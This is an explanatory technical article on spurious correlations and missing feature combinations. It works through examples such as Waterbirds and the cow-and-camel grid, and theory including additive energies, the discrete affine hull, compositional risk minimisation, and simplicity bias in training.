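# Spurious correlations and missing feature combinations: why models extrapolate incorrectly

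## What it means for training data to lack a combination of features

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between some property of the input and the right answer that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. A model that relies on the link does well until the link breaks. The phrase comes from statistics, where it means a correlation that does not imply causation (Ye, Zheng et al., *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, 2024). In machine learning, the correlation can be genuine. Most cows do stand on grass, for example, but a model that relies on grass to recognize cows can fail when a cow is somewhere else.

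Cows are the field's stock example. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. For cows in an Alpine pasture the tagger output "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For two photographs of cows on beaches, "cow" was not among its top five labels. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned this into a thought experiment about telling cows from camels, where most cows in the training pictures stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. Change "most" to "all" and the result is the simplest case of the problem:

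| | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| **Cow** | in training | missing |
| **Camel** | missing | in training |

Each cell of this grid is a combination of values for the two features. The two empty cells are missing combinations. For example, the training data contain cows and sand, but never a cow on sand.

The rules "classify by animal" and "classify by ground" both label every training picture correctly, but for a cow on sand, the animal rule outputs "cow" and the ground rule outputs "camel". The rules "cow only if the animal is a cow and the ground is grass" and "cow if either one holds" also fit the training data. Four rules fit because the data fix the output for two of the four combinations of animal and ground and leave two possible outputs for each of the others. A million more pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand would eliminate none of these four rules. Nothing in the pictures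 shows that the labels are meant to refer to the animal, either. The training procedure receives the labels only as 0 and 1, and someone who wanted a terrain classifier could have supplied exactly the same files.

Researchers have built benchmarks whose training data lacks some combinations of features. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) describes Spawrious, a set of AI-generated dog pictures. In one version, each breed has a single background in training, such as forest for corgis and snow for dachshunds, and the pairings change at test time.

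Computer-vision researchers first studied the problem as dataset bias. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a classifier to identify which of twelve image collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance, even though the makers of most of the collections had tried to sample the visual world as broadly as possible. The researchers also trained car classifiers on one collection and tested them on others. Across six collections, average precision (a score for ranking pictures with cars above pictures without) fell from 53.4% on the same collection to 27.5% on the others. The term "shortcut learning" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which argues that it causes many seemingly separate failures of neural networks. The paper defines a shortcut as a decision rule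 that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. It also describes shortcuts in animals, such as laboratory rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls but were smelling the paint.

### Waterbirds and the basic terms

The running example from here on is a dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs in one collection and pasting them onto scenes from another. Gulls, pelicans, mallards and other seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. The water scenes show ocean or lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set Sagawa and colleagues put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The set has 4,795 images. Yang,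 Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, put the most common pairing of bird and background at 3,498 images and the rarest at 56, and the 95% split then gives the other two counts:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| **Waterbird** | 1,057 | 56 |
| **Landbird** | 184 | 3,498 |

The model's task is to output the kind of bird, so the kind of bird is the core feature, the property that the model is meant to use. The background is the spurious feature, which predicts the label in training but may not do so elsewhere. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines these terms formally by splitting the input into two parts, $x^c$ and $x^s$. The part $x^c$ is core if its distribution given the label is the same in training and test, and $x^s$ is spurious if its distribution given the label changes.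 The background in Waterbirds is spurious by this definition because 95% of waterbirds have water behind them in training and 50% do in the test set. A feature can therefore be called spurious only relative to a second dataset where the correlation no longer holds.

A group is the set of all examples that share one combination, so Waterbirds has four. Ordinary training pays no attention to groups. Its technical name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and it looks for the model parameters $\theta$ with the smallest average loss over the pooled training examples, where the loss $\ell$ measures how far an output is from the correct label:

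$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

The average training loss weights each group by its share of the data: $\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n} L_g(\theta)$, where $n_g$ is the size of group $g$ and $L_g$ is the average loss within it. In Waterbirds, the weights $n_g/n$ are 73.0% for landbirds on land, 22.0% for waterbirds on water, 3.8% for landbirds on water and 1.2% for waterbirds on land. A rule that uses only the background gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95.0%) right, but gets every image in the two small groups wrong.

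Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, exposes such a rule at once: the background rule scores zero. Real networks land somewhere in between. (One that Sagawa and colleagues trained with ERM had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%.)

Data are out-of-distribution when they follow a different distribution from the training data. The Waterbirds test set is mildly out-of-distribution because it has the same combinations of bird and background as the training set but splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. An environment is a labelled source of training data, such as one hospital or one country, whose correlations may differ from those of other sources. For example, Arjovsky and colleagues imagine one country where 80% of the cow pictures show green pasture and another where 90% do. Waterbirds as published is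 a single environment. It would have two if its images came in separate batches, say one with 95% of the waterbirds on water and one with 80%. Each batch would still contain all four groups, but in different proportions. Pooling and shuffling the batches, which is common practice, would remove the evidence that the proportions vary.

### Rare combinations, missing combinations and new values

People use "spurious correlation" for training sets that differ a good deal in what they contain. At least three situations need separating:

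| Situation | On Waterbirds | What the training data contain |
|---|---|---|
| Rare combination | 56 waterbirds on land | every value and every combination |
| Missing combination | no waterbirds on land | every value, but not every combination |
| New value | a waterbird in a desert, at test time only | no example of that value at all |

*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) generates the cow-and-camel grid from two numbers: $s$, the share of cows, and $p$, the probability that an animal stands on its usual ground. Cows on grass then have probability $ps$, cows on sand $(1-p)s$, camels on sand $p(1-s)$ and camels on grass $(1-p)(1-s)$. Waterbirds corresponds to $p = 0.95$. As $p$ rises, cows on sand and camels on grass become rarer, and at $p = 1$ they are missing from the data.

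A missing combination differs from a rare one because reweighting cannot correct for it. A common remedy for rare groups is to weight each example by how often its combination should occur divided by how often it does occur in training. To make the four Waterbirds groups count equally, each waterbird on land needs a weight of about 21 and each landbird on land about 0.34. For a missing combination, the divisor is zero and there are no examples to weight. If the training set had no waterbirds on land, the training loss would be the same whatever the model output for them.

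Feature values that never appear in training pose a different problem from missing combinations. A model trained without images of waterbirds on land has still had the chance to learn what waterbirds and land each look like, but it may never have seen a desert at all. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) makes a similar contrast between two benchmarks. CelebA, a set of celebrity faces often used for predicting hair colour, has a rare combination, since only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. Camelyon17, a medical benchmark, has a new value, since its training images come from three hospitals and its test images from a fourth. The camera-trap study by Beery and colleagues also tests on new values, using photographs from locations absent from training.

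The published taxonomies don't draw the lines in quite these places. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, describe each image by its attributes, such as shape and colour. They assume that the process turning attributes into images never changes, and that only the mix of attributes does. They then name three shifts:

- Spurious correlation: two attributes go together in training and are independent at test time, as when most ellipses are blue and most hearts are red.
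- Low-data drift: some value is much scarcer in training than at test time, as when only a handful of red shapes of any kind appear.
- Unseen data shift: some value never appears in training and does appear at test time. Wiles and colleagues require at least two other values of the attribute in training, so that a model has some chance to learn that the attribute doesn't matter.

Unseen data shift is the new-value case. But "spurious correlation" here covers a grid whose unusual cells are nearly empty and also one whose unusual cells are completely empty, so the missing combination has no name of its own. (Low-data drift is about rare values. In Waterbirds neither background is rare, and one combination is.)

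Yang and colleagues don't clearly separate missing attributes from missing combinations. They describe their category "attribute generalization" as covering attributes "totally missing" from the training data, but their formula only requires that an attribute have zero probability given a particular label. A missing combination also meets that condition. They include the dataset NICO++ in this category, although all six of its contexts occur in training and only some pairings of those contexts with its 60 classes have no images.

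The definition that does isolate missing combinations comes from Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*. Write $z$ for a combination, $p$ for the training distribution and $q$ for the test distribution. Let $\mathcal{Z}^{\times}$ be every combination one can assemble from values that each occur somewhere in training. A compositional shift then satisfies two conditions:

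1. $p(x \mid z) = q(x \mid z)$ for every $z$ in $\mathcal{Z}^{\times}$. A waterbird on land looks the same whether it turns up in training or at test time.
2. The test data include at least one combination that the training data lack, and every test combination lies in $\mathcal{Z}^{\times}$. New pairings may appear, new values may not.

The standard Waterbirds dataset has all four combinations of bird type and background in both training and test. Researchers had to remove the 56 waterbirds on land from the training data to create a missing combination. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) also notes that earlier work often assumes the same groups appear in training and test. A good score on the usual spurious-correlation benchmarks is therefore mostly evidence of how a model handles rare combinations, and it may not carry over to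 missing ones.

### Why an ordinary test set does not reveal the problem

Developers usually test a model on a randomly chosen part of the available data that they held out from training. The test examples then follow the same distribution as the training examples, so any combination missing from the full dataset is also missing from the test. In the cow-and-camel grid, both rules score 100% on any test set drawn this way, however large.

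In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it fell to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between shape and location, because it had learned where the objects were. At least three rules fit the original pictures: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test with the original arrangement can tell these rules apart, but a test with randomised sizes would rule out the pixel-counting rule.

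When a combination of features is rare, an ordinary test set contains only a little evidence about how a model handles it. A model that classifies birds only by background would score about 95% on a Waterbirds test set with the training proportions, and many people would be satisfied with that. Measuring accuracy separately for each group would help, but the rare groups would be tiny. At training proportions, only about 68 of the 5,794 test images would show waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the test set for this reason, which they could do because they made the images themselves. They note that they could not produce more examples of the rare groups for their other datasets, including CelebA.

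### Failures of information and failures of learning

A model might call a waterbird on land a landbird for either of two reasons. Several rules may fit the training data but give different answers for this picture, and the model learned a wrong one. Fixing this failure of information requires new data or a new assumption. Alternatively, the training data, together with some stated assumption, may have determined the right answer, and the model got it wrong anyway. A better training method might be enough to fix this failure of learning.

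The assumption has to be stated because data alone almost never determine the answer for an unseen case. One simple assumption is that the label depends on only one feature, either the bird or the background. In the cow-and-camel grid, the matching assumption rules out neither the animal rule nor the ground rule. A model that calls a cow on sand a camel does so because the training data lack the information needed to choose between those rules.

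In standard Waterbirds, 240 training images contradict the background rule. Under the one-feature assumption, only the bird rule is left, so a model that still uses the background has failed to learn. Mahajan and colleagues' version has no waterbirds on land, but its 184 landbirds on water still contradict the background rule, so the bird rule is still the only one left under that assumption. Without the assumption, another rule also fits all three remaining groups perfectly: label an image "waterbird" only if it shows a waterbird on water. This rule gets every waterbird on land wrong. That error is a failure of learning if one accepts the assumption, and otherwise a result of missing information in the training data.

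Assumptions can also come from the model's design, which can make up for what the training data lacks. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in the image, could not have taken the location shortcut with the stars and moons, even if it had been trained on the same pictures.

Small groups make the sorting harder. The ERM network from Sagawa and colleagues classified every Waterbirds training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, and still had that worst-group accuracy of 60.0% on new images. A large network can memorise 56 exceptions and still use the background to classify everything else. Under the one-feature assumption this counts as a failure of learning, because even one waterbird on land refutes the background rule. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption, and someone who allows for mislabelled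 or odd pictures will want more than one counterexample. How many more is a matter of judgement.

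## Theory: when seen combinations determine the answer for unseen ones

Under the one-feature assumption, three Waterbirds groups were enough to determine the label of the fourth. That assumption is about labels, whereas most of the theory of missing combinations makes assumptions about how the features of a scene together produce the input picture.

As with labels, the data alone don't determine the answer for a missing combination. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general method for constructing counterexamples, which takes a model that fits the training data and arbitrarily changes its settings for one unseen condition. The altered model still fits the training data, so only a restriction that ties the unseen condition to the seen ones can exclude it.

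### The additive energy assumption

The restriction that Mahajan and colleagues use is about the probability of a picture given its features. Write $x$ for the picture and $z = (z_1, \dots, z_m)$ for its combination of $m$ features. They assume that

$$p(x \mid z) = \frac{1}{Z(z)} \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i(x, z_i)\Big).$$

Each $E_i$ is an "energy", a penalty that is low when the picture fits the value $z_i$ and high when it doesn't. The number $Z(z)$ scales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. For a waterbird on land, taking logarithms gives

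$$\log p(x \mid \text{waterbird, land}) = -E_{\text{bird}}(x, \text{waterbird}) - E_{\text{ground}}(x, \text{land}) - \log Z.$$

One penalty measures how badly the picture fits "waterbird", another measures how badly it fits "land", and the picture's probability depends only on their sum. No penalty depends on the bird and the background jointly. A picture is probable only when both penalties are low, so the formula works like a logical AND.

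The assumption is weaker than it may look. Each penalty can depend on every pixel in an arbitrarily complicated way, so the bird and the background need not occupy separate parts of the picture. But for any fixed bird, a picture's log probability under land minus its log probability under water must equal $E_{\text{ground}}(x, \text{water}) - E_{\text{ground}}(x, \text{land})$ plus a constant. A given picture must therefore favour land over water to the same degree for waterbirds as for landbirds, apart from that constant. Mahajan and colleagues also assume that every picture has a nonzero probability under every combination, which matters a good deal.

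### From three Waterbirds groups to the fourth

To find out which groups the assumption ties together, write each combination as four digits, one each for waterbird, landbird, water and land, with a 1 for every value that applies. (This is called one-hot coding.) A landbird on land is then $(0,1,0,1)$, a landbird on water is $(0,1,1,0)$ and a waterbird on water is $(1,0,1,0)$. Add the first, subtract the second and add the third:

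$$(0,1,0,1) - (0,1,1,0) + (1,0,1,0) = (1,0,0,1).$$

The result is the code for a waterbird on land, the missing combination. This is an affine combination because the weights $+1$, $-1$ and $+1$ sum to 1 (the weights in such a combination can be negative). Each energy is a sum of one term per feature, so the same weights give the energy of the missing combination. Subtracting the energy of landbirds on water from that of landbirds on land leaves the difference between land and water. Adding that difference to the energy of waterbirds on water gives the energy of waterbirds on land.

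Now suppose the training data contain only the diagonal, waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. With weights $a$ and $b$, the possible sums are

$$a\,(1,0,1,0) + b\,(0,1,0,1) = (a, b, a, b).$$

A waterbird on land is $(1,0,0,1)$. Its first digit requires $a = 1$ and its third requires $a = 0$, so no weights produce this vector. The grid of cows on grass and camels on sand has the same structure.

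### The same sum with four Gaussians

Mahajan and colleagues illustrate the recovery with an example that can be worked by hand. Two features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each take the value $-1$ or $+1$. The "picture" is a point in the plane, drawn from a Gaussian (a round, bell-shaped cloud) centred at $(z_1, z_2)$ with variance 1 in each direction. The training data contains equal numbers of points from the clouds at $(+1,+1)$, $(-1,+1)$ and $(+1,-1)$, and none from the cloud at $(-1,-1)$.

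The log density of a cloud is $-\tfrac12$ times the squared distance to its centre, minus $\log 2\pi$. Add the log densities of the clouds at $(-1,+1)$ and $(+1,-1)$ and subtract that of the cloud at $(+1,+1)$. The terms $(x_1-1)^2$ and $(x_2-1)^2$ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel:

$$-\tfrac12\big[(x_1+1)^2 + (x_2+1)^2\big] - \log 2\pi.$$

This is exactly the log density of the missing cloud.

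Ordinary training does not use this sum. At $(-1,-1)$, the centre of the missing cloud, the best possible classifier of the first feature for data from the three seen clouds gives a probability of 53% to the wrong value, $+1$. If all four clouds were equally common, the correct value would have a probability of 88%. In a simulation by Mahajan and colleagues, a classifier trained by ERM failed on the missing cloud. With the additive energy assumption, the three clouds determine the right answer, so by the report's definition the error is a failure of learning. But the classifier was already optimal for its training distribution, so no optimiser or larger sample would have corrected the error. Correcting it requires a training procedure that builds in the assumption.

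### The discrete affine hull

Mahajan and colleagues define the discrete affine hull of the seen combinations as the set of all combinations whose one-hot codes are affine combinations of the seen codes. They prove that if the true and the learned distributions both have the additive energy form, and agree on every seen combination, then they agree on every combination in the hull. The proof takes three steps:

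1. For a seen combination $z$, the two densities are equal. Taking logarithms shows that the learned total energy equals the true total energy plus some number $C(z)$ that does not depend on the picture.
2. An unseen combination $z'$ in the hull has a code $\sum_z \alpha_z \sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z)$ is the code of $z$ and the weights $\alpha_z$ sum to 1. Adding up the equations from step 1 with these weights shows that the learned energy of $z'$ equals its true energy plus $\sum_z \alpha_z C(z)$.
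3. That leftover is again a constant, so it can only multiply the whole density by a fixed factor. Both densities must integrate to one, so the factor is 1.

The guarantee fails completely outside the hull. If no weights produce the code of $z'$, then by linear algebra there is a list of numbers, one for each feature value, that sums to zero over the values in every seen combination but not over the values in $z'$. Multiplying these numbers by any function $\alpha(x)$ of the picture and adding them to the energies leaves the distribution for every seen combination unchanged but changes the distribution for $z'$.

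For example, suppose the training data cover only the Gaussian clouds at $(+1,+1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. We can add $\alpha(x) = -5x_1 - 6x_2$ to the energy for "first feature is $-1$" and subtract it from the energy for "second feature is $-1$". The cloud at $(-1,-1)$ involves both energies, so the changes cancel, and the cloud at $(+1,+1)$ involves neither. But the unseen cloud that belongs at $(-1,+1)$ involves only the first, so it moves to $(4,7)$. Other choices of $\alpha$ could move it anywhere else. The original and changed models both have the additive energy form and fit the training data perfectly, so even if we assume that form, the training data don't contain enough information to locate this cloud.

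### A graph test for two features

With two features, one can check whether a combination lies in the hull by drawing a graph instead of solving equations. The graph has a dot for every value of each feature, and a line joins two dots when their values occur together in training. A missing combination is recoverable exactly when a path connects its two values.

The Waterbirds dataset without its waterbirds on land shows why a path is enough. The path from "waterbird" to "land" runs through "water" and "landbird", and its three lines are the three seen groups. If the lines have alternating signs, starting with a plus, each value in the middle of the path cancels because it lies on two neighbouring lines with opposite signs. Only "waterbird" and "land" remain, which gives the same sum as before. This also works for longer paths. A path from a bird to a background always has an odd number of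 lines, so the last sign is a plus and the signs sum to 1.

If no path connects "waterbird" to "land", the counterexample from the previous section applies. It adds $\alpha(x)$ to the energy of every bird reachable from "waterbird" and subtracts $\alpha(x)$ from the energy of every reachable background. In each seen combination, either both values are reachable or neither is, so its total energy stays the same. "Land" is not reachable, so the prediction for a waterbird on land changes. Mahajan and colleagues prove that an equivalent test is correct and credit Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma (2022) with an earlier result that uses this kind of graph.

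Here is the test on an invented dataset of four dog breeds and four backgrounds, in which six combinations occur:

| | Forest | Snow | Beach | Desert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Corgi** | seen | seen | undetermined | undetermined |
| **Dachshund** | recoverable | seen | undetermined | undetermined |
| **Bulldog** | undetermined | undetermined | seen | seen |
| **Labrador** | undetermined | undetermined | seen | recoverable |

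The graph has two separate pieces, one with corgis, dachshunds, forest and snow, and one with the other breeds and backgrounds. A combination is recoverable exactly when its breed and background are in the same piece. Pictures of corgis on beaches would join the pieces and make all 16 combinations recoverable from seven. In the version of Spawrious where each breed has a single background, each piece contains one breed and one background, so no unseen combination is recoverable.

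Counting the combinations each value appears in is a poor substitute for the test. If we filled in the two recoverable cells of the table with real pictures, every breed would appear on two backgrounds and every background behind two breeds, but eight cells would still be undetermined.

### How many combinations are enough

The graph for two features with $d$ values each has $2d$ dots, and connecting them all takes at least $2d - 1$ lines. For ten breeds and ten backgrounds, that is 19 of the 100 possible combinations. With $m$ features, the minimum is $m(d-1) + 1$. One way to reach it is to start from a baseline combination and change one feature at a time to each of its other values.

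Nobody chooses the contents of most datasets so carefully, so Mahajan and colleagues also ask what happens when the seen combinations are random. If one draws $s$ combinations uniformly, with repeats allowed, and

$$s \ge 2c\,(md + d \log d),$$

then the hull contains all $d^m$ combinations with probability greater than $1 - 1/c$, provided that $d$ is large enough. Take five features with 100 values each, which makes ten billion combinations, and let $c = 10$ for a probability above 90%. The bound comes to about 19,200 draws, roughly two for every million combinations. (A careful choice would need only 496.)

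The bound is useless for small grids. With two features of two values each and the same $c$, it requires 108 draws from a grid of four cells. The bound is also approximate, which is another reason it requires $d$ to be large. The version in the paper's appendix has an extra term that raises the figure of 19,200 to about 21,200.

The condition that combinations are drawn uniformly is the more doubtful one, since a spurious correlation is by definition a departure from it. For example, a dataset with a thousand breeds, each on its own background, contains a thousand combinations but permits no extrapolation. Extrapolation depends more on whether the seen combinations connect the values than on how many combinations there are.

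### Compositional risk minimisation

The hull theorem concerns the probability of whole pictures, which is hard to model. A classifier only needs the probability of the features given the picture. Compositional risk minimisation (CRM), the training method Mahajan and colleagues propose, gets the same extrapolation from a classifier. CRM requires training pictures labelled with both the bird and the background.

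**Step 1: train an additive classifier.** The network outputs one energy for each feature value, so four numbers for Waterbirds. Each seen combination receives the score

$$-\sum_i \hat{E}_i(x, z_i) + \log \hat{p}(z) - \hat{B}(z),$$

where $\hat{p}(z)$ is the combination's share of the training data and $\hat{B}(z)$ is a learned bias term. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. Training then minimises the usual classification loss, with the whole combination as the label.

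**Step 2: recompute the bias terms.** The bias stands in for $\log Z(z)$, which belongs to the combination as a whole and doesn't split into one part per feature. Training therefore yields no bias for a missing combination. CRM calculates one for every combination, seen or unseen, as

$$B^{\star}(z) = \log \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\frac{\exp\big(-\sum_i \hat{E}_i(x, z_i)\big)}{\sum_{\tilde z\ \text{seen}} \exp\big(-\sum_i \hat{E}_i(x, \tilde z_i) + \log \hat{p}(\tilde z) - \hat{B}(\tilde z)\big)}\right],$$

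where $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}$ means the average over training pictures. The formula looks opaque, but it has a simple reading. If step 1 has found the true energies and biases, the denominator is $p(x)$, the overall density of training pictures. Dividing by $p(x)$ and then averaging over pictures drawn from $p$ is the same as integrating the numerator over all possible pictures, and that integral is $Z(z)$ by definition. In this way pictures of the three seen groups supply the missing constant for the fourth.

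To classify a new picture, CRM scores every combination of bird and background with the new biases, replaces the training shares with the shares expected at test time (equal shares if these are unknown), and sums over backgrounds to get a probability for each kind of bird. On Waterbirds with one group withheld, using the learned biases instead of the new ones lowered worst-group accuracy from 78.7% to 55.7%.

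Mahajan and colleagues prove that CRM's output equals the true test probabilities if the additive energy assumption holds, the test combinations lie in the hull, the test shares are right and the classifier from step 1 is exact for every possible picture. The last condition is the hardest to meet because it covers pictures typical of the missing group. If the four Gaussian centres are moved out to $(\pm 5, \pm 5)$, the centre of the missing cloud is 10 units from the nearest seen centre. The density of the nearest seen cloud at that point is about $10^{-22}$ of its peak, so no real training set would contain a point there. The theorem still holds for infinite data, but with a finite sample the classifier's output in that region depends on how the network extends the functions it learned elsewhere.

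### Adding pictures and combining them by a known rule

*Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) gets similar guarantees by assuming that the decoder, which draws a picture from its features, adds up one picture per feature, $x = g_1(z_1) + g_2(z_2)$. The additions and subtractions from the Waterbirds example then apply directly to the pixels. Unlike CRM's results, these also cover data without labels for the features.

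Assuming an additive decoder is much narrower than assuming an additive energy. Mahajan and colleagues point out that an additive decoder produces exactly one picture for each combination of features, whereas an additive energy allows a distribution of pictures. An additive decoder also requires the effects of features to add up pixel by pixel, and those of shape, size and colour don't. Making a square red does not add a fixed red patch to the canvas, because where the red goes depends on the shape. The two assumptions coincide when each feature controls its own pixels.

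Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, replace the sum with any smooth enough rule $C$ for combining parts:

$$f(z) = C\big(\varphi_1(z_1), \dots, \varphi_K(z_K)\big).$$

Each $\varphi_k$ draws one component, such as one object, and $C$ assembles the drawings. The model has to learn each $\varphi_k$, but its designer must know $C$ and build it in. Two conditions on the training data then guarantee correct pictures for new combinations. "Compositional support" means that every value of each component that occurs at test time also occurs in training. "Sufficient support" means that, for each value of one component, the other components vary enough to reveal all of that component.

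Wiedemer and colleagues tested this on pictures of two sprites (simple coloured shapes), with the position, shape, size and colour of each as input. In training, only one sprite varied freely at a time. The back sprite was otherwise fixed at one setting, and the front sprite at one of two. A standard network reproduced new pictures of this kind with an $R^2$ of 0.948, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always outputting the average picture, but its $R^2$ over all combinations of sprites was $-0.500$. A network with the combining rule built in scored 0.957 on pictures of the training kind and 0.951 over all combinations. Both networks had about the same number of parameters and fitted the full range of combinations when trained on it, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the standard network's failure.

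### When one object hides another

The additive energy assumption allows no joint effect of two features on the picture, so a case with a strong joint effect is a good test of it. Take a single pixel. Its brightness is 0 when nothing is there, 1 when there is a disc and 3 when there is a square. A square in front of a disc hides it, so the brightness is 3 with both:

| | No disc | Disc |
|---|---|---|
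| **No square** | 0 | 1 |
| **Square** | 3 | 3 (missing from training) |

Suppose first that the camera adds Gaussian noise of the same size in every case. The three seen combinations connect all the values, so they pass the graph test and the additive energy model gives a definite answer. Adding and subtracting log densities gives a Gaussian centred at $3 + 1 - 0 = 4$, but the correct centre is 3. More data would only reduce the uncertainty around this wrong answer. The additive energy assumption fails whenever the square hides the disc completely, because the pixel gives no evidence about the disc when the square is present. The assumption would require the pixel to give no evidence about the disc without the square either, but a lone disc is plainly visible.

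Without noise, the result is different, because an energy can forbid a brightness altogether. For example, if "square" allows only 3, "no square" allows 0 or 1, "disc" allows 1 or 3, and "no disc" allows 0 or 3, then each of the four combinations allows only the correct brightness. So additive energies can describe a hidden object. But if "square" instead allows 1 or 3 and "disc" allows only 1, the three seen combinations come out as before, while a square with a disc now has brightness 1, as if the disc were in front. The theorem doesn't exclude this second set of rules because it applies only when every picture has a nonzero probability under every combination, and here each combination gives most pictures zero probability.

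Pictures of a square alone and a disc alone don't show which one goes in front when they overlap, so that information has to come from somewhere else.

Wiedemer and colleagues supply it through $C$, which specifies that the first sprite covers the second. The training data must still show enough of the sprite behind. When they trained on pairs of sprites with nearly matching properties, so that the front sprite always covered some of the same parts of the other, the average $R^2$ over all combinations fell to 0.589 and varied widely between runs. With a somewhat wider range of pairs, it was 0.945. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A version with transparent layers reached 0.979, although no training set could meet the formal condition for it.

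Training data can also supply the information by showing the same interaction elsewhere. In *Learning by Analogy*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) give the example of a peacock eating rice. A model might assemble this from pictures of peacocks and pictures of chickens eating rice, because both birds have beaks. They assume that pictures arise through layers of hidden variables, from whole objects down to parts. A model can then assemble a new combination if, for each hidden variable, some training combination includes all the inputs that variable will receive. Different variables may rely on different training combinations. For the square and the disc, pictures of squares covering triangles could serve the same purpose as the pictures of chickens, if the model represents "covered by a square" independently of what lies underneath.

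Waterbirds is a fairly mild case because the pasted bird hides part of the scene in all four groups, and the kind of bird has little influence on how the rest of the background looks. In real photographs, the bird and background can change each other's appearance more. A duck on a lake sits partly below the surface and casts a reflection, and neither effect is visible in pictures of ducks on grass or of sparrows by the water.

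### What it costs to allow interactions

One can also add interaction terms to the model, but training must then cover more combinations. Yi and colleagues calculate how many are needed when features are either present or absent. If each feature contributes only its own term to the log density, it is enough to see the baseline and each feature alone. If pairs of features also have their own terms, every pair must appear in training as well. For ten features, this raises the requirement from 11 combinations to 56, out of 1,024. With only two features, as in Waterbirds, adding a term for the pair means that all four combinations must be in the training data, which leaves no unseen combinations to extrapolate to.

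Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, try to avoid that drawback. Their method, DExtrI, learns from data in which only one variable is active at a time, such as measurements of single drugs, and predicts the effect of several together. Average responses to single drugs are not enough to make this prediction. Suppose the average response to doses $x_1$ and $x_2$ is $f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + c\,x_1 x_2$. The last term is zero whenever either dose is zero, so the average responses in single-drug experiments are the same for every value of $c$.

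DExtrI gets around this with an assumption about noise. With two variables and one interaction term, its model is

$$Y = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + g\big(\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + h(\varepsilon)\big),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $g$ is a curved function. The noise enters before $g$ is applied, not after. Let both doses run from 0 to 1 and both $\beta$s equal 1. Without noise, single-drug experiments would show $g$ only between 0 and 1, while the two drugs together can reach 2. With noise inside, some single-drug measurements also push the input of $g$ beyond 1, and so reveal the part of the curve that the combination needs. To make use of them, DExtrI fits the whole distribution of responses at each dose instead of the average. The interaction part must always rise with the noise, so that each percentile of the responses corresponds to one level of noise.

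Šola and colleagues prove that, under strict assumptions, the single-variable data determine the response to every combination of doses within the tested ranges. The main theorem requires $g$ to be built from exponentials and polynomials but not to be a polynomial itself. If there are several interaction terms, the noise must also enter them in sufficiently different ways. The neural networks that implement the method do not enforce all of these assumptions.

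Their drug experiments are a fair test of whether the assumptions are close enough to reality. In one collection, with 11,856 measurements of single cancer drugs for training and 358,560 measurements of combinations for testing, DExtrI had a mean squared error of 1.05, compared with 1.68 for a neural network without interaction terms and 2.52 for an ordinary network trained by ERM. These errors are in units of the variance of the training responses, so even the smallest is large. In ALMANAC, a second and much bigger collection, the model without interactions did best, at 0.73, against 0.82 for DExtrI and 0.81 for ERM. The single-drug measurements alone would have given little basis for choosing between the models.

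## Theory: why training settles on the easier of two features

When several rules fit the training data, training ends with only one of them. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes the parameters in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual version, each step uses a small random batch of examples. Gradient descent doesn't distinguish core features from spurious ones. The rule it finds depends on how quickly each feature lowers the loss.

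### Simplicity bias

An early answer was that training settles on the simplest feature. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. If high values go with one label and low values with the other, one piece is enough. In a "5-slab" feature, the two labels alternate across five intervals, so the boundary needs four pieces.

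Shah and colleagues built a dataset with one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, each of which predicts the label perfectly. The trained networks used only the linear feature. Shuffling the values of the other 49 between examples didn't affect how well the outputs separated the two labels, while shuffling the linear feature reduced the separation to chance. Without the linear feature in the data, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the slab features and reached 100% accuracy, so the networks had the capacity to use those features.

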